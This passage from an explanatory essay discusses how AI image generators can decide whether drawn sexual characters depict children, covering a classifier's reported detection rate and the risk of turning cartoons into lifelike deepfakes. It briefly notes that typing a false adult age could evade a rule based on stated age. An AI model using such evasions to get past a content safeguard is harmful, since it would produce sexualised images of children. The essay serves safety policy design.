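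A developer could go by a character's stated age, but then any user could evade the rule by typing "aged 25". Going only by appearance would close that loophole but would also block some drawings of adults. Britain's Coroners and Justice Act 2009 puts more weight on appearance, treating a drawn figure as a child if the predominant impression is of a child, even if some of its physical features are not those of a child.

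For sexual images, the safest rule is to treat a character as a child if either the description or the overall impression suggests one. The system would then refuse to depict a character with a childlike body even if the user calls the character an adult, and would refuse a character described as 14 even if the body looks adult. Wrongly refusing an adult character is the less serious mistake, because it only denies the user a picture, while the opposite mistake produces a sexual image of a child.

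If a generator permits adult content, its developers can also make it draw adult characters as unmistakably adult. Film classifiers lack this option because they judge finished drawings. Drawing characters this way would resolve many honest requests without a refusal. It would still frustrate users who want the character to look like a child, which is the purpose of the rule.

Automated tools can apply such a rule to drawings, though not perfectly. In November 2026, OpenAI released a CSAM classifier and offered it free to vetted organizations. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that in tests by SafetyKit, an early tester, the tool detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children. That is encouraging because other classifiers often miss stylized images. But the detection rate doesn't measure how many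 drawings of youthful adults the tool would flag by mistake, and those are the hard cases. Human reviewers would also disagree about some of them, so users need a way to appeal.

### Can someone turn a cartoon back into a lifelike picture?

If people can easily convert a stylized image into a photorealistic one, a rule that permits the cartoon may give only temporary protection. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (March 2025) reported that the model could produce photorealistic pictures and transform pictures that users supplied. OpenAI now advertises turning sketches into polished images, and in September 2026 it warned that, without safeguards, its newer model's "heightened realism" could allow more convincing deepfakes. These documents show that generators can add realism to a picture, but not how often people use them on harmful cartoons.

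An image generator that turns a cartoon into a lifelike image has to invent details the cartoon leaves out, such as skin, lighting and the exact shape of a face. A lifelike version of a cartoon killing is therefore poor evidence of what happened, but viewers may not know that. If the cartoon kept a real person's features, the lifelike version might resemble that person closely enough to humiliate them or deceive others.

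Developers can limit the problem within their own products by judging every edit as a new picture, even when the original cartoon was acceptable. OpenAI checks the written request, any uploaded picture and the finished image. Those checks no longer apply once a user downloads the cartoon and opens it in another company's tool. The remaining risk from a painted battle between invented soldiers is mostly that someone will pass off the lifelike version as news. The chance that another tool could make a sexual cartoon of a classmate lifelike is one more reason for the first generator to refuse to create it.
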